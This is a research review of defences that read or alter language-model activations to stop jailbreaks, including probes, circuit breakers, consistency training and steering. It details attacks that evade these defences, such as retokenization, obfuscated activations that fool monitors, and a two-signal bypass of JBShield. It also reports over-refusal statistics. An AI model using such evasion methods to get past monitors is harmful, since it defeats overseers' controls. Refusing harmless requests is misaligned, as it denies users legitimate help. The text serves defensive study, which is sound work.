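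Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tested several defences on Llama-3.1-8B against a cipher attack, which re-encodes the request and always succeeded on the unprotected model. Circuit breakers stopped it 34% of the time. They also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81 to 48, although Zou and colleagues had reported no loss of usefulness. The choice of harmless training text could explain the difference, and Sheng's team was comparing circuit breakers with its own method. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, dispute the original claims of robustness.

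### Training on disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training doesn't require anyone to guess what the next disguise will look like. At each step, a search looks for the small change to the model's activations that does most to make it misbehave. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change:

minimise over weights [ maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε [ loss(h + δ) ] ]

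Here h is the activation, δ is the change and ε is the largest change allowed.

Suppose the model refuses when the rain-gear number is at least 0.7, and a plain umbrella question gives 0.9. With ε set to 0.4, the search can push the number down to 0.5, and the model answers. Training then lowers the threshold to 0.5. The model now refuses Ana's story, which gave 0.6 at the early check, although no training example mentioned a violin. It still answers the vaguer story, which gave 0.3.

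A harmless question about raincoats that gives 0.55 would now be refused too. A larger ε covers more disguised requests but also more harmless ones, so developers have to include harmless requests in the training to limit mistaken refusals. The repeated search also makes training slower and more complicated, which is one reason Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, looked for a simpler method.

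### Matching the plain request

Models that answer a disguised request often refuse the plain version. Irpan's team at Google DeepMind therefore used the model's behaviour on the plain version as the target for the disguised one, so nobody has to write example answers or label the requests.

The researchers collected requests that the model refused in plain form but answered inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play or a long list of harmless requests. This gave them between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. They then tried two kinds of training. One teaches the model to answer the disguised version with the reply it gave to the plain version. The other teaches it to have the same activations for both.

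A preliminary experiment suggested that matching activations could work, though it tested a different weakness, the tendency to agree with a user who proposes a wrong answer. The researchers copied a small Gemma model's activations from a neutral version of a question into the model as it read a leading version. The model then resisted the wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

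But matching replies worked far better on jailbreaks. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests written to look harmful.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Match activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Match replies | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On ClearHarm, one of the attack collections, matching replies cut the attacks' success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse substantially more of the harmless requests that look alarming. Ordinary users send few such requests, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be lower. Irpan and colleagues chose the settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training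 would help.

Activation matching may have done worse because it covered only a small part of each prompt. Matching every token made training unstable, so the researchers matched only the tokens that both versions share at the end. If the plain version of Ana's message ends "How do I mend my umbrella?" and the disguised one ends "How do I mend my violin?", the shared ending is only the question mark and the template tokens. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* instead matches the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, and its results on jailbreaks are competitive with those of the earlier methods.

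Consistency training can also spread bad behaviour, since it copies whatever the model does on the plain version of a request. Irpan's team removed examples where the model's response to the plain version was unsafe. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven methods from the wider family of consistency training on 108 models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. The training generally made models less likely to exploit flaws in a scoring system but more likely to flatter users.

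### The same text in different tokens

A role-play changes a request's wording, and people can disagree about whether it still asks for the same thing. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, November 2026) describes an experiment that keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens. Software normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but "umbrella", for example, could reach the model as "umb" and "rella" instead of as one token. A filter that reads text wouldn't detect the change, because every letter is the same.

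Models can usually read text split into non-standard tokens, but they refuse harmful requests in that form less reliably. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, gave no unsafe replies to 200 harmful requests in their standard tokens. Random splits succeeded in 22.8% of attempts, and splits chosen by an automated search succeeded in 40.0%. Ordinary chat users can't choose how their text is split, since that requires an open-weight model or a service that accepts tokens directly.

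To repair the gap, Wolf and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model read each prompt in standard tokens while the copy in training read it in eight other ways. One version of the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each next token of a reply:

difference = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

Here p is the frozen copy's probability and q the trained copy's. If the frozen copy gives 90% to a word that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins an answer, while the trained copy gives 50% to each, the difference is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It falls to zero when the probabilities match. Another version compares activations at the last template token, in every layer:

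difference = ‖h_trained − h_frozen‖² / ‖h_frozen‖²

The division stops the later layers, where activations are larger, from dominating. In both versions, the training prompts mixed harmless instructions with harmful requests, none of which appeared in the test.

| Training | Attack success | Safe but alarming questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Model's own replies, standard tokens only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
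| Mild random cuts in prompts and replies | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Prewritten answers and sampled refusals, varied cuts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency: same reply | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Consistency: same probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency: same activations | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Same probabilities, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |

Further training in standard tokens barely helped, so the protection came from the unusual cuts. The cuts also had to be thorough, because the version that matches probabilities still let 16.5% of attacks through when it was trained on milder ones. The three main consistency methods can't be ranked, because results varied more between runs of the same method than between methods.

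Training on prewritten answers protected the model equally well, but it lowered the model's mathematics score by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for matching probabilities. Its rate of mistaken refusals was also much higher in the original run, at 23.5%, but this is weaker evidence against it because two repeats gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

The bottom row of the table shows why harmful examples matter. Training on harmless prompts alone removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for the disguised and plain versions of a harmful request, yet most of the attacks still worked. Evidently, bringing the activations closer together isn't enough if refusal depends on the difference that remains. After training on harmful prompts alone, the model refused too much, rejecting 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

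Llama Guard 3 judged the replies, and it tends to overcount successful attacks. In an earlier round of the experiment, a person read 56 replies it had labelled unsafe and found harmful help in 39. A different judge gave lower attack success rates throughout but also found large reductions.

### What the training repaired

Wolf and colleagues also trained two probes on the original model, one to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and one to identify a harmful prompt's topic. With standard tokens, the harm probe classified all 63 test prompts as harmful. Random cuts reduced the share to 60.3%, and the attack's chosen cuts reduced it to 31.7%. The topic probe's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 58.7% under attack, but random cuts lowered it by the same amount. The search therefore found cuts that hid the harm from the refusal mechanism without obscuring the topic any more than random cuts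 did, which is close to what a code word needs to do.

After consistency training, the same harm probe recognised 92.1% of attacked prompts when the training matched probabilities and 98.4% when it matched activations. The probe had not been retrained, so the harm signal had returned in the form the probe originally detected. Combining this training with a probe might make both more effective.

### Does the protection carry over?

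Random spelling errors raised the original model's rate of unsafe replies from zero to 19.5%. Consistency training brought the rate down to 1% or less, even though the training included no misspelled text. The results are less reassuring for attacks that add a machine-made string. The table gives the attack success rate and the change in two test scores, in percentage points, for three small models.

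| Model and training | Added-string attacks that worked | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 41.0% | – | – |
| Same probabilities | 22.5% | −7.5 | −2.4 |
| Same activations | 17.0% | −2.4 | −29.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 46.5% | – | – |
| Same probabilities | 73.5% | −9.2 | −10.4 |
| Same activations | 24.5% | −54.1 | −9.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B, none | 65.5% | – | – |
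| Same probabilities | 81.6% | −3.3 | −3.9 |
| Same activations | 45.5% | −4.7 | −4.2 |

Matching probabilities made these attacks more successful on two of the three models. Matching activations made them less successful on all three, but it ruined Gemma's ability to do mathematics and severely damaged Llama's general knowledge. The trained Gemma model also gave degenerate text, such as one repeated token, in answer to 29% of the safe questions that sound alarming. The damage was much smaller on OLMo, the largest of the three, but three models are too few to show that size was the reason. Over-refusal also varied, and on Llama matching probabilities raised it from 6% to 19%.

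Code words would be harder to train on than unusual tokens. Wolf and colleagues prove that training on prompts split into unusual tokens leaves the best possible model unchanged, because the text and the right reply stay the same. But the right reply to "How do I mend my violin?" depends on the story before it, so a developer would need to train on stories about concerts as well as stories like Ana's. Otherwise, the model might learn to refuse ordinary questions about violins.

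Variety in the requests also matters. Training that matched output probabilities let through 2.2% of sampled attack attempts on Llama with the full set of prompts, but 20.6% with an eighth as many distinct prompts and eight times as many cuts of each. Training that matched activations throughout the reply kept the rate near 1% in both cases. If code words behave similarly, rewriting a few forbidden requests with hundreds of different surface words may work much less well than covering more topics, at least when the training compares outputs.

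### Steering while the model runs

Developers can also edit activations during use, without changing the weights. The crudest method adds the refusal direction for every request. When Wolf and colleagues did this for 80 recut requests that had obtained unsafe answers, the model refused 78.7% of them. But in an earlier round, adding the same amount made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that strengthening the individual components linked to refusal caused similar trouble, substantially lowering scores on general tests.

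AlphaSteer, the method from Sheng and colleagues, tries to push only where a push is needed:

h′ = h + λ · Δ · P · h

P is a projection that removes every part of an activation that harmless requests use. Δ turns what remains into a push towards refusal, and λ sets the strength of that push. If harmless activations varied only in the instrument number, P would turn (x, y) into (0, y). A concert review at (1, 0) would become (0, 0) and get no push, while Ana's "violin", at (0.2, 1.2), would become (0, 1.2) and get a strong push.

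But if the service also answers questions about raincoats, harmless activations use both numbers and P leaves nothing to steer with. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room for steering, but the sample of harmless requests still has to be broad. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that also read images, and reports that too small a sample slightly harmed performance on harmless tasks.

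AlphaSteer raised the share of cipher attacks that failed on Llama-3.1-8B from zero to 63%, nearly twice the figure for circuit breakers. Sheng and colleagues report that this did not compromise the model's general abilities. The result is the most direct evidence that changing activations can stop a re-encoded request. However, more than a third of the attacks still worked, and a cipher looks much less like ordinary text than Ana's story does. JBShield, whose detector appeared in the FrameShield comparison, also has a steering version that strengthens signs of harm in prompts it flags. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports an adaptive attack that gets past JBShield.

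If the hidden concept becomes clear only as the model starts to answer, steering based on the prompt may come too early. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) therefore combines AlphaSteer with a probe that checks the first tokens of the reply and stops the model if they look harmful. In November 2026 Mitra announced that errors in the evaluation code had undermined the published results, so there is no reliable evidence yet of how well the combination works. A theoretical result still stands. A defence that decides whether to act by comparing one layer's activation with a harmless reference can't catch an attack whose activation lies inside that reference. In the example, P would give no push to a disguise that left "violin" at (1, 0). *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) describes another system that halts a reply, often after only a few tokens, and adds a refusal.

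### Skipping layers

Each layer adds something to an activation, so skipping a layer leaves out what it would have added. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) use this to disrupt jailbreaks. A small classifier at each layer estimates how likely the prompt is to be a jailbreak, and the system skips the layers where the estimate is high.

They tested it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't be counted as the defence's successes. Skipping whole layers blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the replies to six of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention part blocked 61 jailbreaks and disrupted eight harmless replies. With so few harmless prompts, the true disruption rate for skipping whole layers could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

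Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent replies to jailbreaks as successful defences. That is reasonable if the only aim is to withhold instructions, but some of the 78 successes therefore came from breaking the model's ability to write. The study also doesn't measure how skipping affects the model's mathematical ability or general knowledge. The jailbreaks were mostly role-plays and orders to ignore the rules, and none came from automated searches.

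Skipping layers could defend against a code word by making the model take it literally. If the system left out the last two layers in the four-layer example, "violin" would stay at (0.6, 0.6) instead of reaching (0.2, 1.2), and the model might explain how to glue a cracked instrument. But the system skips a layer only if its classifier detects a jailbreak there, and the classifiers were trained on prompts that look nothing like a story about walking home in the rain.

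## Where do latent-space defences fail?

A probe trained on plain questions about umbrellas can learn to recognise the idea of an umbrella or only the word. Its training examples may not reveal which. Suppose the model's activation has a third number, which is 1 if the text contains the word "umbrella" and 0 if it doesn't. In every forbidden training example, the rain-gear number and the word number are both 1, and in every harmless example both are 0. Two very different probes then give the same scores throughout training:

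score A = 4 × rain gear − 2

score B = 4 × word − 2

In Ana's story, the rain-gear number ends at 1.2 and the word number stays at 0. Probe A gives 2.8 and flags the message, while probe B gives −2 and lets it through. If someone asks what an "umbrella term" is, A gives −2 and lets the question through, while B gives 2 and flags it. Probe B makes the same two mistakes as the umbrella list, even though it reads activations.

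### Probes that learn words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for this problem in seven open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their probes read each model's internal state in the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. On unfamiliar collections, they mostly failed. One probe on Gemma 3 27B scored 99.4% on familiar collections but flagged nothing in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Across all seven models, the probes caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench.

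That probe's training data may explain the 0.0%. Its harmless examples were mostly instructions, and its harmful examples came from a collection of forbidden questions, so it may have learned to tell questions from instructions. HarmBench consists largely of instructions, and such a probe would label nearly all of it harmless.

Simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. Wording alone was therefore enough to do well on those datasets, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on it.

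A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent but keep the sentence pattern, much as "How do I mend an umbrella?" might become "How do I mend a trumpet?" On three models, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then reworded the rewrites to change the pattern too, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Some of the first rewrites were odd because the instructions asked for replacements that sound or look like the original. One turns a phrase about money into "lauder clothes", which even a person might mistake for a misspelling of something harmful.

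The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process. A probe that depends on such words would miss Ana's message, which contains none. One that depends on sentence patterns might catch "How do I mend my violin?", but it would also flag that question whenever a violinist asked it.

Reading a different layer didn't help. Probes on the first, middle or last layer of three models caught only 23% to 46% of the requests in AdvBench when trained on another collection. More complex classifiers also failed on the harmless rewrites. Yet three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when the researchers asked them whether prompts were harmful. The models could evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had not learned to detect that distinction. The comparison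 is incomplete because the researchers report no such test on the harmless rewrites or on XSTest.

### Does broader training help?

Defenders of probes can reply that these probes were unusually limited. Each was trained on at most 500 prompts from each of two collections, one harmful and one harmless, and read a single token in a single layer. Deployed probes are trained on much more varied data and read every token, although Google's also use only one layer.

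In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to test whether probes can detect harmful prompts from datasets they weren't trained on. The study measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe scored 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the score was 0.912. This is still far better than guessing, but the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

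AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so a probe can have a high AUC and still perform badly at a particular threshold. On HarmBench, the probe's accuracy was 43% when it read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read the last template token.

Part of the trouble is that, after Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the resulting 17 were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. If a dataset contains only harmless office emails, a probe can do well by recognising emails. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. Several standard remedies, including rebalancing the examples and removing the features that identify datasets, did not close the gap. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used 29 datasets and still found a drop from 0.998 to 0.918 for its best design. It concludes that the probes learn a mixture of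 intent and the surface features of particular datasets.

Changing how the probe reads the model may help more. Kramár and colleagues tested Google's probes on published jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 70.5% of these jailbreaks, while the probe they selected missed 2.4%. The selected probe did much worse on the attacks rewritten as narratives, so a probe that catches known jailbreaks may still miss requests disguised in a new way.

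Another approach is to ask the model to classify the prompt. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction to do this after the user's message, use a probe to read the activation at the end of the instruction, and then discard the instruction before the model replies. On datasets left out of training, this raised the AUC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model that was already close to the maximum. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well, so David and Fomin don't claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself. The method could help detect requests hidden in code words, because the model processes the instruction after reading the whole story, but they didn't test any.

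Probes seem to pick up something beyond vocabulary. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that probes outperformed a word-based classifier on prompts from an outside source, though neither was adjusted after training. They also warn that recognising a harmful request is different from predicting whether the model will answer it, and that a test of one doesn't establish the other.

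### Attackers who aim at the monitor

Those who argued for reading activations assumed that an attacker can't hide a concept from the defence without ruining the model's answer. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*. They trained their probes only on ordinary harmful and harmless text, but the better designs still caught more than 90% of the prompts from a typical jailbreak method while flagging 1% of harmless ones.

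The researchers then built attacks meant both to obtain a harmful answer and to keep the monitor's score low. These attacks often cut detection from 100% to 0%, while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time. Attacks built against one monitor frequently evaded others too, so keeping a monitor's design secret offers limited protection.

Retraining the monitor didn't solve the problem. In each round, Bailey and colleagues trained it on all the attacks so far, and it learned to recognise every one. But even after more than 70 rounds, a new attack could still get past it. They conclude that a model can represent harm in very many ways, and that a monitor trained on some of them won't necessarily recognise the rest. They saw no clear sign of the defender gaining an advantage, though this might have happened eventually.

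On a harder task, where the attack had to conceal database code from a monitor, the model still wrote the code but made more mistakes. Harmful answers may also have become less accurate, since the 90% figure comes from StrongREJECT, which doesn't check whether an answer is correct. The assumption therefore fails for answers that only need to look useful, but may partly hold for answers that have to work.

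Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful activations instead of reporting them, did no better against a determined attacker. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for a powerful class of attack on their two protected models. Schwinn and Geisler made a few changes to the attack and reached 100% on both. Some of that increase came from generating 20 replies to each request and counting the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. With one reply per request, the rates were 57.2% and 51.7%. The same attack reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't unique to this defence.

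These results come from attackers with unusual access. The attacks by Schwinn and Geisler and the strongest ones by Bailey and colleagues altered the model's input in ways that no typed message can, which requires a copy of the model. Schwinn and Geisler call this kind of attack unrealistically strong for models that a company keeps on its own servers. Bailey's team also made attacks from real tokens, using the model's and the monitor's numerical outputs. Those attacks evaded every probe to some extent, but the team tried only 20 requests, and the strings did not have to read naturally, so a perplexity filter might have caught many of them.

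None of these attacks used code words. Ana can't see a probe's score, and she can only write sentences the model will understand. But she can try "trombone" if "violin" fails, and her message gives a perplexity filter little to detect. Kramár and colleagues, who work with a deployed system, say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### JBShield and its successor

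JBShield looks for two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both pass their thresholds. Its developers reported that a standard automated attack, adjusted to evade it, never succeeded on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* repeated the test in May 2026 with an attack designed more carefully around the two-signal rule, and its success rate averaged 46.2% across five configurations.

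The rule makes the attacker's job easier because it blocks a prompt only when both scores pass their thresholds, so lowering one is enough. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, and a prompt scores 0.6 for harm and 0.9 for a jailbreak. Reducing the harm score to 0.4 gets the prompt through, even if the jailbreak score stays very high. The actual attacks followed this pattern, with the jailbreak signal present in every one but the harm signal passing its threshold in at most 1.1%.

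The 46.2% figure excludes requests for which the search found no candidate attack. If those count as failed attacks, 214 of 500 attempts succeeded, or about 43%. JBShield's steering version let through between 23.5% and 30.7%.

The same researchers built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. From 100 plain harmless requests and 100 plain harmful ones, it learns which combinations are normal for each group. It then flags any prompt that is far from both groups, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

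d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Here f is the prompt's list of 15 numbers, μ is the list of the group's averages, and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With only one number, d is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose harmless requests average −0.3, harmful ones average 0.3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. An attack that pushes a harmful request down to 0 puts it three standard deviations from each average, so a threshold of two would catch it. A plain harmful request at 0.3 would pass, because RTV flags only unusual prompts and relies on the model to refuse ordinary harmful ones.

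With its threshold set to flag 5% of normal prompts, RTV caught all 164 attacks built against JBShield. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them. The researchers then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Suppressing refusal moves the 15 numbers away from the harmless pattern that would avoid detection, so the attacker's two goals conflict. But all these tests used a single model, and the researchers haven't tried the kind of attack that defeated similar detectors in Bailey's tests, which needs direct access to the model's input numbers.

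They also ran both systems on existing attacks, with 50 prompts of each kind, and several of these re-encode the request.

| Attack | JBShield caught | RTV caught |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |
| Riddle-like hints | 99% | 100% |
| Split requests | 97% | 100% |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 77% | 58% |

The first four rows look very good for catching re-encoded requests, but they don't show how RTV would treat a harmless question in Zulu, because the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, an English collection. RTV might flag that question too, simply because Zulu is far from the plain requests it learned from. It might flag a programmer's harmless Base64 for the same reason.

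The last row is probably the best guide to code words, since prompts that use them are also written in fluent English. The researchers explain that such prompts produce activations close to those of harmless ones. RTV also reads activations only at the last five tokens, so it could catch Ana only if the hidden meaning of her "violin" had affected the activations there.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

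A defence can also fail by treating innocent people as attackers. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, studied a signal that needs no trained probe. At each token, they applied the logit lens to get probabilities for the next token, then measured how uncertain those probabilities were, a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over all tokens v

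Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.33 when one has 90% and the other 10%. The researchers scored each prompt by how consistently entropy moved in one direction from token to token. For Llama and Qwen, harmful prompts tended to have more downward steps.

About two thirds of the way through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this score separated three harmful collections from two harmless ones with an average AUC of 0.941. When the researchers replaced the harmless prompts with ones from JailbreakBench, which are meant to resemble harmful requests, the AUC fell to 0.348. It fell from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and here it means that the score usually rated harmless prompts as more like attacks than harmful ones.

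Nikolenko and colleagues call this "a diagnostic rather than a failure", since ordinary users rarely write such prompts. They also accept that the score measures how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. Their layer-by-layer results support this, since the AUC on Llama was already 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, before most of the model's processing of meaning. A few of the supposedly harmless prompts are debatable, which may have lowered the scores somewhat, but others are clearly legitimate, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste.

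A low error rate on ordinary traffic does little for the people who write such prompts, including nurses, security staff and novelists. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured the effect on them using pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. If the umbrella service banned only repairs, the harmful request might be "How do I mend a broken umbrella?" and the harmless one "How do I draw a broken umbrella?"

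Probes trained on broad datasets for five models, with thresholds set to catch about 95% of harmful requests, wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. The probes in Wang's study flagged far more, so sensitivity to alarming words depends on how a probe is built. But on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the probes for the five models flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones, with the highest rate on Llama (69 of 70).

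The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a harmless request on one topic could score higher than a harmful one on another, so no single threshold separated the two groups well. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad collections flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs largely fixed this. Probes trained this way reached an AUC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs left out of training. However, a word-counting classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, and adding a probe's predictions to a text classifier's did not measurably improve the results. Even carefully matched pairs can contain clues in their wording, and a probe may be using those clues to separate them.

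### What a fair test of re-encoding needs

Code words allow a test to separate words from meanings more cleanly, because the same word can stand for different things. The table shows how two crude detectors would handle five kinds of message for the umbrella service. One detector looks for the word "umbrella", and the other for any word used in a strange sense.

| Word in the text | What it stands for | Correct decision | Word detector | Strangeness detector |
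|---|---|---|---|---|
| "umbrella" | An umbrella | Flag | Flag | Allow |
| "violin" | An umbrella | Flag | Allow | Flag |
| "violin" | A violin | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| "violin" | A kite | Allow | Allow | Flag |
| "umbrella" | A kite | Allow | Flag | Flag |

The kite rows are the harmless controls. Without them, the strangeness detector would get a perfect score on the two "violin" rows, and we could mistake it for a detector of hidden umbrellas. The stories should also share as much vocabulary as possible, since a detector could otherwise pick out Ana's story from words like "rain" and "wind". Running a simple word counter on the same messages would show whether such clues remain.

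A test has to use disguises that are new to the defence. Replacing "violin" with "trombone" in a familiar story is a weak test because the rest of the story stays the same. A better test would leave whole groups of stories, surface words and forbidden topics out of training, as Fomin did with datasets. It could also leave out whole families of disguise, to check whether a probe trained on code words detects a forbidden request written as a riddle.

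Researchers should set each defence's threshold on separate harmless messages and then keep it fixed, so that every defence operates at the same false positive rate. They should also report the rates for the controls and for ordinary traffic separately. Establishing a low rate requires many examples. If a defence flags none of n harmless messages, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. For the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, that is 1.2%, or 12,000 wrongful flags per million harmless messages. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless messages with no flags.

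Finally, an attacker who knows how the defence works has to try to beat it. In tests of code words, the attacker should be limited to readable text, as a chatbot's users would be, and the study should state how many tries they had and whether they could see the monitor's scores. The results should count only messages that the unguarded model understood and answered, because otherwise the defence gets credit for disguises that would have failed anyway. Mitra proposes a check of this kind, along with tests of whether a probe reacts to surface features such as the length of a template. These remain useful even though errors undermined the paper's own results. Researchers should also check the accuracy of the answers the attacker gets, which is possible if the forbidden subject is harmless, such as umbrella repair.
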